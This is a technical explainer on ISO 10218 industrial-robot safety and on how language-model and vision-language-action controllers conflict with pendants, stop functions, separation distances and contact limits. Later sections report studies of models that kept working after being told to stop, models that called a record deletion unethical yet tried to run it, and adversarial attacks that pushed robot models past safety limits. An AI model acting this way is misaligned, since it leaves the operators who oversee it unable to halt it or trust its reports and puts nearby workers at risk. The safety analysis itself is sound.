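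Manufacturers enforce this in different ways. The pendant interface kit in Motoman's *MLX300 MLX Pendant with EtherNet IP Safe Reduced Hardware Option* requires an installer to unplug the robot's own pendant before connecting another, so two pendants can't be active at once. ABB's RobotStudio developer documentation, *Control Station Write Access*, describes a software permission called write access, which only one control station can hold at a time. The local station can take it from a remote one at any moment and in any mode. Software outside the robot has to request it, and can do so only after someone has enabled external control on the pendant.

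This arrangement suits a language model, but write access is too broad. According to RobotStudio, write access covers all the controller's resources once granted, and the actions that require it include changing programs, operating modes and the safety configuration. A program that only needs to request "load blank" would therefore receive far more power than it needs. By default, write access also survives a restart, a lost connection and a change of operating mode. It would be safer for the integrator to give write access to a small conventional program that accepts only skill requests from the model.

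### Pendants without a cable

When a pendant has a cable, a technician can see which arm it controls and can stop the arm by pulling out the plug. A wireless pendant needs other ways to do both. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new clause on cableless and detachable pendants (5.7.8.4 of Part 2) covers pairing, detection of a lost signal and unique identification of the robot being controlled. Without that identification, if the shop bought a second, identical arm, a technician could stand beside one arm and move the other.

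If a wireless pendant loses its connection, the robot has to stop, because the pendant can no longer send a stop command. In the 2011 edition, losing the connection in manual mode triggered a protective stop, and restoring the connection could not restart the robot without a separate, deliberate action. The edition also required manufacturers to prevent confusion between active and inactive emergency stop buttons, for example through proper storage, because someone in an emergency might reach for a disconnected pendant.

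### Guiding the arm by hand

Hand-guided control lets a person steer the arm as well as stop it. OSHA describes a worker guiding a robot to grasp a heavy box and place it on a truck. The robot carries the weight but moves only while the worker directs it and presses a hold-to-run control. Unlike teaching with a pendant, hand guiding happens in automatic mode, as one part of the robot's task.

If the loading arm had this function, a worker could guide an awkward casting into the milling machine by hand. The model might send a handover request, but it could not affect the arm's movement until the worker had finished and the control system had returned to the program. ISO also links the clause to the directive's section on vibration, because the person's hands are on the machine.

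### A technician enters the cell

Suppose the gripper camera has slipped, and a technician needs to go in and straighten it. The arm is carrying a blank at 2 m/s. The technician should press the normal stop first, but forgets and opens the gate.

The gate switch triggers a protective stop, and the arm stops moving half a second later. Before it does, the model sends the request "remove finished part", based on an older camera image. The control system discards the request because the arm is locked. The technician then turns the selector to manual, takes out the key and walks in with the pendant. When the model sends the request again, single point of control blocks it because only the pendant can command motion.

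The technician holds the enabling device in its middle position and presses a motion key to bring the camera to eye level. The arm rises at no more than 250 mm/s. Suppose a fault disables the block and a third request from the model gets through. The arm swings towards the rack, and this motion is briefly allowed because the technician is still holding the device in its middle position. Speed monitoring still stops the arm if it exceeds the limit. The startled technician lets go or squeezes harder, and either reaction stops the arm.

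If the enabling device also failed, the emergency stops on the pendant and outside the fence would remain. They are the last resort because someone has to notice the problem and press one. The model sends three commands in this sequence, and the technician's safety never depends on whether the reasoning behind any of them was sound.

### Why typing "stop" is not an override

These functions share the principle that an override must work even if the controller it overrides malfunctions or issues conflicting commands. The gate switch would also have stopped the arm if the model had crashed, misread the camera image or kept sending commands to finish the part.

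The robot's ordinary controller may do the braking in category 1 and 2 stops, but that braking isn't the safety-relevant part. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from the documentation for one of its motor drives, explains that the protection in a category 1 stop comes from the power cut that follows. A separate circuit can cut the power after a set time even if the controller never braked. In a category 2 stop, the separate monitoring provides the protection. Universal Robots treats its force limit similarly. When the arm presses too hard against something, the standard controller backs it off, but this movement isn't part of the safety function. The safety controller allows a fixed time for it and then stops the robot.

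A language model could have a similar role, slowing the arm or choosing a convenient place to pause, provided that something else stops the arm when the model doesn't. A worker who types "stop" into a tablet has no such backup, and depends on the tablet, the network and the server all working, and on the model interpreting the message correctly and deciding to act on it. In experiments, some language models have carried on with a task after being told to stop. Even a model that always obeyed couldn't stop the arm if its server froze halfway through a skill.

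A stop button on the tablet's screen has the same weakness if its signal goes through the model's software. It would be better to label it "pause" and avoid red, so nobody mistakes it for an emergency stop. The button is still useful for instructions like "finish this part, then wait". The model can also be allowed to send a stop request, for instance when it detects a crooked blank in the gripper, as long as nobody's safety depends on that detection.

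## What changes when people and robots share a workspace?

When a fence keeps people away from a robot arm, the arm can move as fast as the job allows. Once a worker shares a space with a powered arm, the arm has to stand still, move only as the worker guides it by hand, keep its distance or touch people only gently. ISO/TS 15066 described a method for each of these, and ISO has moved most of that content into clause 5.14 of ISO 10218 Part 2. A language model's response time can become a safety problem when the arm has to keep its distance, as can the model's choice of object and path when the arm may touch someone.

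Suppose the machine shop removes the fence panel beside the rack so the worker can refill it without opening the gate. A safety-rated sensor on the ceiling now tracks anyone who comes near.

### The four methods

| Method in 2016 | Place in the 2025 edition of Part 2 | What the arm may do while a person is near | What triggers the change | How motion resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Monitored standstill, a safety function (5.5.8) | Stand still with its motors powered | The person enters the shared space | Automatically, once the person has left |
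| Hand guiding | Hand-guided control (5.14.4) | Move only as the person steers it | The person takes hold of the guiding device | The person lets go and leaves, and the program continues |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Same name (5.14.5 and Annex L) | Move by itself, but slow down or stop to keep a minimum distance | The person comes too close for the arm's current speed | Automatically, as the person moves away |
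| Power and force limiting | Same name (5.14.6 and Annexes M and N) | Move by itself and touch the person within limits | The arm exceeds a force or speed limit | Usually after someone has checked the arm and restarted it |

Švarný and Hoffmann (2018) point out in *Safety of human-robot interaction through tactile sensors and peripersonal space representations* that a robot never moves on its own near a person under a monitored stop or hand guiding. They see the real challenge in the other two methods. The 2025 edition no longer counts monitored standstill as a type of collaboration, and IBF Solutions lists only the other three. According to The Robot Report, a Class II robot such as the loading arm needs at least one of those three in a collaborative application, while Class I robots may do certain collaborative tasks without any of them.

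With monitored standstill, the arm stops when the worker walks up to the rack and resumes after the worker has left. Nobody has to press a reset button, as long as the sensor covers the whole space, including the floor behind the rack.

Hand guiding begins and ends with the same standstill. Under the 2016 specification, the arm stops at a handover point, and the worker then steers it with the guiding device. When the worker lets go, the arm stops again and resumes its program only after the worker has left the shared space.

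### Keeping a minimum distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm can keep working near a person as long as it could still stop before the two met. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies two factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors two fields, one inside the other. The arm runs at full speed while the outer field is empty, slows steadily as someone crosses it, and stops when they reach the inner one. Other systems calculate the distance continuously. A test system at the US standards institute NIST, described in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012), measures where people are and how fast they are moving, then sends the robot a stop or restart command.

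The smallest permitted distance is called the protective separation distance. The formula from the 2016 specification is now in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who uses this method and claims compliance has to follow it:

S = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

Suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop at a constant rate. The last column adds a language model that takes 1.5 seconds to respond.

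| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance | With a 1.5 s model call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S<sub>h</sub> | How far the person walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 3.04 m |
| S<sub>r</sub> | How far the arm travels before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m | 1.60 m |
| S<sub>s</sub> | How far the arm travels while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
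| Z<sub>d</sub> | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Z<sub>r</sub> | Uncertainty in the arm's position | Negligible here | 0.00 m | 0.00 m |
| **S** | **Protective separation distance** | | **1.09 m** | **4.99 m** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.09 m. Engineers have to assume 1.6 m/s if nothing measures the person's speed, and 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025). *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a typical uncertainty of 0.1 mm for the arm's position. The allowance for reach depends on the sensor. A scanner at ankle height would need a larger allowance because a person leaning forward has their head and hands well ahead of their feet.

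Solving the same formula for speed gives the fastest the arm may move at a given distance from a person. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.25 m for a common make of arm. With these values, the arm may approach a person at about 1.4 m/s from two metres away and at just under 0.6 m/s from one metre. At half a metre, it must be almost stationary.

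This slows robots in shared workspaces. Parma and colleagues ran a simulation of just over four hours in which an arm under this speed limit averaged 15 per cent of its programmed speed. They and others are therefore testing less restrictive controllers, some of which use control barrier functions, mathematical constraints that keep a system within a safe set of states. In a survey of German integrators cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75 per cent said that safety standards limited the performance of collaborative robots.

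A larger protective field lets the robot arm move faster, but people walking past trigger more stops. Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked over several shifts. For one cell, they calculated that the protective distance could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m and still meet the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent across their two cells.

### Why a slow model can't be in the reaction path

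The reaction path is the chain from the sensor that detects a person to the brakes that stop the arm. An integrator might put the language model in this chain, for instance to judge whether the worker is coming to the rack or just walking past. If the model needs 1.5 seconds for each judgement, the reaction time rises from 0.1 to 1.6 seconds and the protective separation distance from 1.09 m to 4.99 m. Each extra second adds 2.6 m because both the person and the arm keep moving.

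Even if the arm moved very slowly, it would have to stop whenever someone came within about 2.8 m, which is the distance a person can walk in 1.6 seconds, plus the allowances. The worker couldn't get to the rack without stopping the arm, which would defeat the purpose of removing the fence panel. A model this slow therefore can't be in the reaction path of a compact cell.

A faster model would shorten the distance only if it reduced the worst-case response time, which Bricher and Müller explain the safety standards require for every component involved. They tested neural networks that locate people in camera images, using a flashing light bulb to measure the delay until the robot had slowed down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. A language model on a shared server may have no guaranteed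 maximum response time, in which case the integrator would have no number to put into the formula.

The model can still control what the arm does next, as long as the sensor can stop the arm independently of the model. Bajrami and colleagues separated their learned software in this way. Their camera system recommends a size for the protective field, and a safety engineer reviews the recommendation before anyone changes the cell. A camera error can make the recommendation worse but can't disable the scanner. Without this separation, the two companies would not have allowed the system into a working cell.

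### Touching people within limits

Power and force limiting allows a moving arm to touch someone. The limits depend on the type of contact. In *transient* contact, the arm strikes a body part that can move away, such as a forearm in open space. In *quasi-static* contact, the arm traps a body part against something, such as a hand against the door of the milling machine.

In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace the limits mainly to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 turned the results into force and pressure limits for quasi-static contact. Because people tolerate a brief knock better than sustained pressure, it generally doubles the limits for transient contact, but it does not raise them for the skull, forehead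 or face. Annex M of ISO 10218-2 contains the same limits.

A robot can't control directly how much a collision will hurt, but it can control its speed beforehand. The specification therefore treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the soft tissue, and the force is greatest when the spring is most compressed. The highest permitted speed is

v<sub>max</sub> = (F<sub>max</sub> / √k) × √(1/m<sub>R</sub> + 1/m<sub>H</sub>)

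where F<sub>max</sub> is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m<sub>R</sub> and m<sub>H</sub> are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision. For a forearm, the specification uses 2 kg, somewhat more than the forearm weighs, because the upper arm and shoulder move with it. For the thigh of a standing person it uses the whole body, 75 kg. For the robot, it takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the load.

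Suppose the moving parts of a robot arm have a mass of 20 kg. Its effective mass is 10 kg with an empty gripper and 15 kg with a 5 kg steel blank. Picking up the blank reduces the permitted speed by about 16 per cent for a collision with a thigh, but by only 3 per cent for a forearm. The forearm is so light that the robot's extra mass barely changes the force of the collision.

The shape of the blank can matter far more than its weight. At a small point of contact, the force limit is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, so the permitted speed is proportional to that area until the separate limit on total force applies. If the arm turns so that a corner of the blank would touch 0.2 cm² of skin, where a gripper pad would have touched 2 cm², the permitted speed falls by as much as 90 per cent. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition lists rounded edges, larger surfaces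 and soft coverings among the ways to reduce the risk. An integrator can apply these to a gripper, but a shop that mills steel can't pad every blank.

Zanella and colleagues calculated permitted speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, without a tool or load. The middle column below gives average speeds for transient contact, calculated with a separate effective mass for each pose and direction. The right-hand column applies if the arm might trap someone and the integrator uses ISO's simpler estimate of the robot's mass. These slower speeds are also based on a stricter formula for trapping than ISO's.

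| Body region | Body part can move away | Arm might trap the body part |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 2.2 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.7 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Chest | 1.5 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Lower legs | 0.8 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Face | 0.2 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

A robot arm that can't detect which body part it might hit has to move slowly enough for contact with the face to be acceptable. At 0.10 m/s, it would take ten seconds to move a blank one metre. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or a fence to remain the better choice for many faster applications.

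### Are the contact limits right?

Critics have argued both that the limits are too strict and that they are too lax. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which ISO's estimate of the robot's mass was often too high, so robots moved more slowly than necessary. But the effective mass changes with the arm's pose, and in some poses it is higher than the estimate, so the permitted speed is too high.

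Trapping is the more serious problem. ISO applies its lower, quasi-static force limits to it, but still calculates permitted speeds with a formula that assumes the body part can move away. A hand caught against the milling machine can't, so its tissue absorbs nearly all of the robot arm's energy. Zanella and colleagues calculated this case separately and got lower permitted speeds than ISO's, especially for the neck, arms, hands and fingers. They conclude that ISO's approach may underestimate the risk. They also note that the standards barely cover prolonged contact, such as carrying a part together with a robot, which could strain someone even if no single contact exceeds a limit.

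ISO/TS 15066 acknowledges that its limits come from a small set of data. But the limits mark the start of pain, which normally begins at lower forces than even mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. This leaves a margin for error that makes the limited data less of a concern. The margin is less reassuring for trapping, where the formula may allow forces above the threshold.

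Measurement covers part of that gap. Under clause 6.3.3 of Part 2, the integrator must measure contact forces and pressures, and Annex N describes how to do so with instruments that imitate soft tissue. An instrument fixed to a rigid table can't move away either, so it can reveal an excessive force that the formula missed. The integrator still has to choose the right places to measure, which Hartmann and colleagues say takes experience.

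Better data may take some time. According to DIN, an international working group on biomechanical data and validation methods is responsible for ISO 15066-1, the planned successor to the 2016 specification. iTeh Standards lists ISO/DTR 21260, a related draft report on contact with moving machinery in general, as unpublished and referred back to its committee.

### When the controller chooses something new

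A contact assessment applies to particular tools, objects and paths. The loading arm might have six skills and five types of blank, or 30 combinations. The integrator can identify the worst of these, measure them and set the arm's speed accordingly. The language model can then choose any of the 30 in any order without invalidating the assessment.

That changes if the model can go beyond the list, for example by writing its own robot code. Suppose someone asks it to clear metal chips from the rack.

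- **A new tool.** The model has the arm pick up a scraper whose edge would touch 0.1 cm² of skin instead of the gripper pad's 2 cm². The permitted speed could fall to a twentieth.
- **A new height.** The model moves a blank over the rack instead of around it, at the height of the worker's face instead of their chest. For the small arm in the table above, the permitted speed would fall from 1.5 to 0.2 m/s.
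- **A new obstacle.** The model takes a shorter path close to the milling machine, where the arm could trap a hand that previously had room to move away. On the same small arm, the permitted speed for hands would fall from 2.2 to about 0.6 m/s.

The arm might not detect any of these changes. Its force limit is set in newtons, regardless of the area over which the force acts. A force of 100 N produces 50 N/cm² through the gripper pad but 1,000 N/cm² through the scraper. All the safety functions could be working correctly while the pressure on the worker's skin was twenty times what the integrator had assessed.

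The integrator can't simply repeat the assessment each time either. Bajrami and colleagues found companies reluctant to change a cell that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change to the safety concept meant a new risk assessment. A model that finds a new way to do the job every hour would need a new assessment just as often. The instruction handbook must also state the effective masses and contact areas of a force-limited application (clause 7.5.22), but nobody can list these for objects that the model hasn't chosen yet. A VLA that picks up whatever it recognises has the same problem, as does a fixed "pick up object" skill if it accepts any object in the camera image.

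The integrator can instead set the speed for the worst physically possible object, path and body part, though this might leave the arm too slow to be useful. Another option is separation monitoring, which stops the arm before contact, so the object's sharpness matters much less, but its size and weight still matter. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and anything attached to it in the space that a robot may sweep through while stopping. If the model picks up a bar that sticks out 60 cm beyond the gripper, the dangerous area can extend 60 cm further towards the worker, and a heavier bar may also lengthen the braking distance. The integrator can allow for this by using the longest and heaviest object in the cell in the calculation, provided the arm can't reach anything larger.

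## Where do language-model controllers conflict with these requirements?

A language-model controller conflicts with ISO 10218 wherever the integrator relies on the model to meet a requirement. The model has no operating mode that a technician can inspect, it may respond differently to the same situation, and a stop command sent through it works only if the model is working. It also accepts tasks that nobody has assessed. The standard assumes that someone writes and checks the task program before automatic operation begins, but a language model writes or assembles it while the arm is running. How much each conflict matters depends on how the model produces motion.

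### From an instruction to a movement

| Kind of controller | What the model outputs | Time between decisions | What determines the arm's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from fixed skills | The name of a skill and its settings | Seconds to minutes | A skill that engineers have tested |
| Writes robot code | A program | Often minutes | The new program |
| VLA | A short series of movements | A fraction of a second | The model's output |

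With fixed skills, the model reads the order list and a camera image and generates a few words, such as "load blank" and a position in the rack. Conventional software looks up the skill and runs it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models can work this way. The website Human Progress, which quotes the company's description of version 1.6, reports that the model plans a task and calls other software to carry it out, including developer-defined functions.

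Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives a delay of less than a second for the newer version. General-purpose models that reason at length can take far longer. In one set of runs on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot benchmark, the controller averaged 16.7 planning decisions in 32.5 minutes, about one every two minutes, according to the Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* from 华尔街见闻.

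Some language models control a robot by writing a program, running it, checking the result and revising the program. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests this approach on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time, which is close to what a loading arm does, but no model could reliably load a dishwasher.

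Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks language models first and second among all the robot-control systems in its index, ahead of models built only for robots. On one benchmark with real robots, the top language model is still slow, taking about 30 minutes for each task it completes, and it finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. These limits may not last, since the leading system's odds of beating an older reference model have doubled about every five weeks since September.

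Some developers have the model output positions for the gripper instead of a whole program. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), another Chinese report, describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra did this and conventional software calculated the joint angles. The arm put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When a developer had the model drive a four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model couldn't keep up. Anthropic reports that models from earlier in 2026 also mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

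VLAs are built for that faster work. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a visual encoder that turns camera images into numerical features, a language model that combines these with the instruction and often the joint positions, and an action decoder that turns the result into commands. Some decoders generate the command one number at a time, as a chatbot generates words, which takes longer for robots with more joints. Others predict all the numbers at once, or turn random noise into a movement in a few steps.

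Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) predict several actions from a single observation. If the arm carries out 20 actions a second and the model predicts ten at a time, the arm moves for half a second before new images affect its path.

Google DeepMind's latest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is the company's most capable, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in a trial at working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers with 96 per cent success. A reasoning model tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many attempts the figure covers or how long the trial lasted. It also offers a VLA that runs on the robot itself, so the arm doesn't have to wait for a distant server (Google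 DeepMind, 2026).

Fixed skills are the easiest to reconcile with ISO 10218, but they may not perform best. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts when it chose preset movements from text descriptions, and in 90 per cent of attempts at a harder task when it controlled the movement from camera images. This is one company's experiment, and skills designed for a single machine should do better than general-purpose movements. Still, results like these give integrators a reason to let the model do more than choose from preset skills.

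### A mode that nobody can inspect

The control system of the loading arm stores its current state, such as "automatic, locked", as a variable. A technician can read it, and other safety equipment can act on it. A language model has no equivalent. Li and colleagues write a VLA as a probability distribution:

π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>≤t</sub>, l)

The controller's formula gives the probability that a model with trained weights θ produces action a at time t, given the camera images and joint readings so far (o) and the instruction (l). It has no term for the operating mode. An integrator can add the mode selector's position to the inputs, but that position only shifts the probabilities, as the instruction and images do.

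*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) makes the same contrast between language models and state machines. A state machine represents its state explicitly, while a language model has to infer it from its context, which is the text and images it has received and generated so far.

RoboColiseum tested what happens when part of that context is missing. With its full history, the controller put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the history, it succeeded in two. In the other two, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same attempt to place it. Four layouts are a small sample, but the explanation is simple: a model that can't see its earlier attempts has no way of knowing that they failed. Over a long shift, developers often have to shorten or summarise the history, which could remove a line such as "selector turned to manual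 at 10:40".

Asking the model which mode it is in doesn't solve this, because the answer is just generated text and the model's next action may contradict it. Yu and colleagues gave seven models access to files and code, then told them to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six objected in words, but four of those six used their tools anyway. In one published example, the model called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record. Yu and colleagues call this *safety drift*.

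The study can't show how often current models do this, because it tested models from 2023 and 2024, ran each one once under these conditions, and counted any tool use as a failure, even reading the file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused and then did nothing, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. But the results do show that a model's statement about what it will do is weak evidence of what it does next.

### Transitions that vary

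The state table for the loading arm permits exactly one result for each combination of state, event and blocking conditions. A language model normally generates text by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Developers can make it always choose the most likely token, which makes the output nearly repeatable for identical input. But two camera images of the same rack are never quite identical, so the output can still vary.

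Repeatable output can also be wrong every time. Yu and colleagues used the most repeatable setting throughout, yet one of their seven models, Llama-3.1, got stuck on a harmless request to calculate an average profit. In their example, the model found the correct answer early, then repeated the same calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. Engineers call this a *livelock*, meaning that the system stays active but makes no progress. Livelocks were more common in tasks that posed an ethical dilemma, where four of the seven models got stuck at least once.

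If the loading arm's model got stuck like this, it might request "load blank" again and again while the milling machine was full. The control system would reject each request, and the shop would lose some production. The result would be much worse if the integrator had relied on the model to slow the arm when a worker approached, because the arm could stay at full speed while the model repeated an earlier step.

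Small changes in wording can also affect how a robot acts. In a RoboColiseum task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. Given a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it properly with both arms. Developers can use such hints to correct errors, but a reworded line in the order list could also change how the arm picks up a blank. Artificial Analysis now tests whether a model's decision holds when the options are moved or reworded.

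The best current models are more consistent than others, but still far from perfectly consistent. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks about scientific images, three times each. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them, or 64 per cent. These tasks are harder than telling steel from aluminium, so the loading arm's model should do better, but it also has to interpret images.

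Even a small error rate produces regular failures when a model makes decisions all day. Suppose a model makes a decision every 30 seconds and complies with the operating mode 99.9 per cent of the time. In an eight-hour shift it makes 960 decisions, so it violates the mode about once. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a mode selector, although it would be impressive for a planner.

Timing varies as well. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can identify from video when one step ends and the next should begin, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Google reports an accuracy of 91.3 per cent and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 2 m/s travels almost two metres in that time.

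### A VLA can keep moving after its camera fails

When a wireless pendant loses its connection, the robot has to stop. When a vision-language-action (VLA) model loses its camera image, it keeps producing movements from whatever input it has, and any rule to stop the robot has to be added outside the model.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T. They either blacked out the image from one camera or froze it, so that the model kept receiving the same old picture. The table gives their results for π0.5 in 150 runs per condition, with the wrist camera faulty from the start.

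| Result for π0.5 | Camera working | Image black | Image frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Share of time touching objects other than the target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Runs with a sustained force above 100 N | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Runs in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

Either fault ruins the task, but the frozen image makes the robot far more dangerous. For about a second, the arm moves almost exactly as it would with a working camera. But the image still shows the arm where it was before it moved, and after two and a half to four seconds, the direction of its commands is almost unrelated to the normal one.

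Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, which tried to put a block into a bowl ten times per condition. The arm succeeded every time with working cameras and never with a faulty wrist camera. When they blacked out only the camera that watched the whole scene, it succeeded nine times, but in two of those nine runs it also touched something it shouldn't have. Recording only whether the block reached the bowl would have missed this. In simulation, one effect of freezing was that joints moved close to the ends of their range. The real arm didn't consistently do this, so the percentages in the table may not carry over to a factory.

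Deliberate interference can also push a model past safety limits. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on ISO/TS 15066 to define three kinds of violation: coming too close to a person with a dangerous tool, moving too fast, and touching forbidden objects. Under attack, two learned models committed violations in 52 per cent of cases in the most serious category, "critical", 67 per cent in the "dangerous" category and 50 per cent in the "risky" one. The rule about forbidden objects is broader than the specification, which limits contact with people. The rates don't measure how often a model breaks the limits without interference. But they matter for an arm on a network, because they show that nothing inside these models reliably enforced a distance or a speed.

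### Stop commands that go through the model

Whether a typed "stop" works depends on the model, as the worker's tablet example showed. The problem differs between the three kinds of controller.

A model that picks skills might read new messages only between decisions. At the pace of the RoboColiseum runs, a worker's message could go unread for up to two minutes while the current skill continued.

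When a model controls a robot by writing code, a worker's message to the model may not reach the program that is moving the robot. The robot's controller runs the program once the model has sent it, and the model may then be idle. If the program contains a loop that moves chips off the rack until the camera detects none, the loop continues whatever the worker types to the model. To end the program, the model would have to send a separate command, and this works only if the integrator has provided one.

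A VLA responds faster, because a new instruction can affect the next chunk of movements. But "stop" is an instruction like any other, and the model's response to it depends on its training. According to Li and colleagues, most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations that people have recorded and labelled with instructions. If few of those demonstrations show someone interrupting a task halfway, the model has little to imitate when it is told to stop.

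The model's reply also doesn't prove that the arm has stopped. Safety drift involves this kind of mismatch between words and actions. A worker who reads "I have stopped the robot" and reaches into the milling machine is relying on that message instead of the measurements of the arm that a monitored standstill uses.

### Tasks that nobody assessed

A risk assessment covers foreseeable uses, but language models are attractive mainly because they can take on tasks nobody planned. In the Artificial Analysis test, the same model played melodies on a toy piano, moved chess pieces and fitted parts at a conveyor.

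*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) arranges control methods in five levels, from fixed routines to generalist systems that need only a high-level instruction or a demonstration. Each level requires less manual engineering than the one below. But integrators also find out what the robot will do by doing that engineering. An engineer who programs the "load blank" skill, for example, learns how close the gripper comes to the machine door.

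An integrator could try to preserve the limits by telling the model to refuse anything outside its intended use. Models have become much better at refusing harmful requests, but some still get through. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind tested models with several hundred dangerous prompts that looked like normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, or all but about one in 200, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

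Requests made without malicious intent are a harder problem because the model has no bad intent to detect. If asked to clear metal chips from the rack, a helpful model will start scraping them off.

Kube and colleagues also assessed how ready 324 robot models are for industry, using 149 criteria in areas such as safety, response time, perception and the cost of integration. A language model helped judge whether each model met each criterion, under deliberately strict rules, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of experts. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most were strong in just a few areas. A low score means that an integrator who buys the model still has much of the engineering to do, but not necessarily that the model performs badly, because the criteria include the tools and support around a model as well as its abilities.

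### When does the task program come into existence?

ISO's definitions imply that someone creates a task program and someone verifies it before the robot carries it out in automatic mode. The manual modes exist largely for creating and verifying the program. A language model creates at least part of the program during automatic mode, after the worker has closed the gate and pressed start.

Whether a language-model controller breaks the rules depends on what counts as the program. The program could be the fixed software, including the model, its prompt and its list of skills, or each plan the model generates could be a new program. ISO's public definitions don't settle which reading is correct, and both have awkward consequences.

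Conventional robots that use cameras to pick parts from a bin are a good precedent for treating the fixed software as the program. The arm takes a slightly different path each time, but nobody calls each pick a new program. The 2020 draft also accepted programs generated from sensor data.

This reading works well for the loading arm's fixed skills. Six skills allow more than 60 million ten-step sequences, too many to test. But if every skill starts and ends with the arm in the same resting position, any sequence consists of movements the engineers have already watched, and the 30 combinations of skill and blank cover every path. The order still matters, because loading two blanks in a row would push the second into the first. Conventional code can prevent this by checking that the machine is empty, and an engineer can test that check in advance.

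Verification works less well when the model writes code. An engineer could give the model 100 instructions and count how many it carries out correctly, much as Artificial Analysis did. That would measure the success rate, but the draft defines verification in terms of the robot's path. From a score of 61 out of 100, the engineer can't tell where the arm goes in the other 39 attempts, or where it will go on the next instruction.

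The software also has to stay fixed. If the model is part of the program, then a new model version or a reworded prompt is an edit that someone has to verify. A company that provides the model over the internet might update it without the shop noticing. Notes that the model saves for itself raise the same problem. Artificial Analysis dealt with this by starting every scored attempt from a copy of the same files, but a model that keeps learning while it works would continually change its own program.

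The other reading, in which every plan is a new program, fits code-writing models better, because they produce new instructions for motion, which is how the draft defines a task program. Someone would have to verify each program before the arm ran it in production. This might be practical for a program the shop will use for a week, but hardly for one it needs once. If the program reacts to camera images, a successful trial run may not show how the arm will move on the next run.

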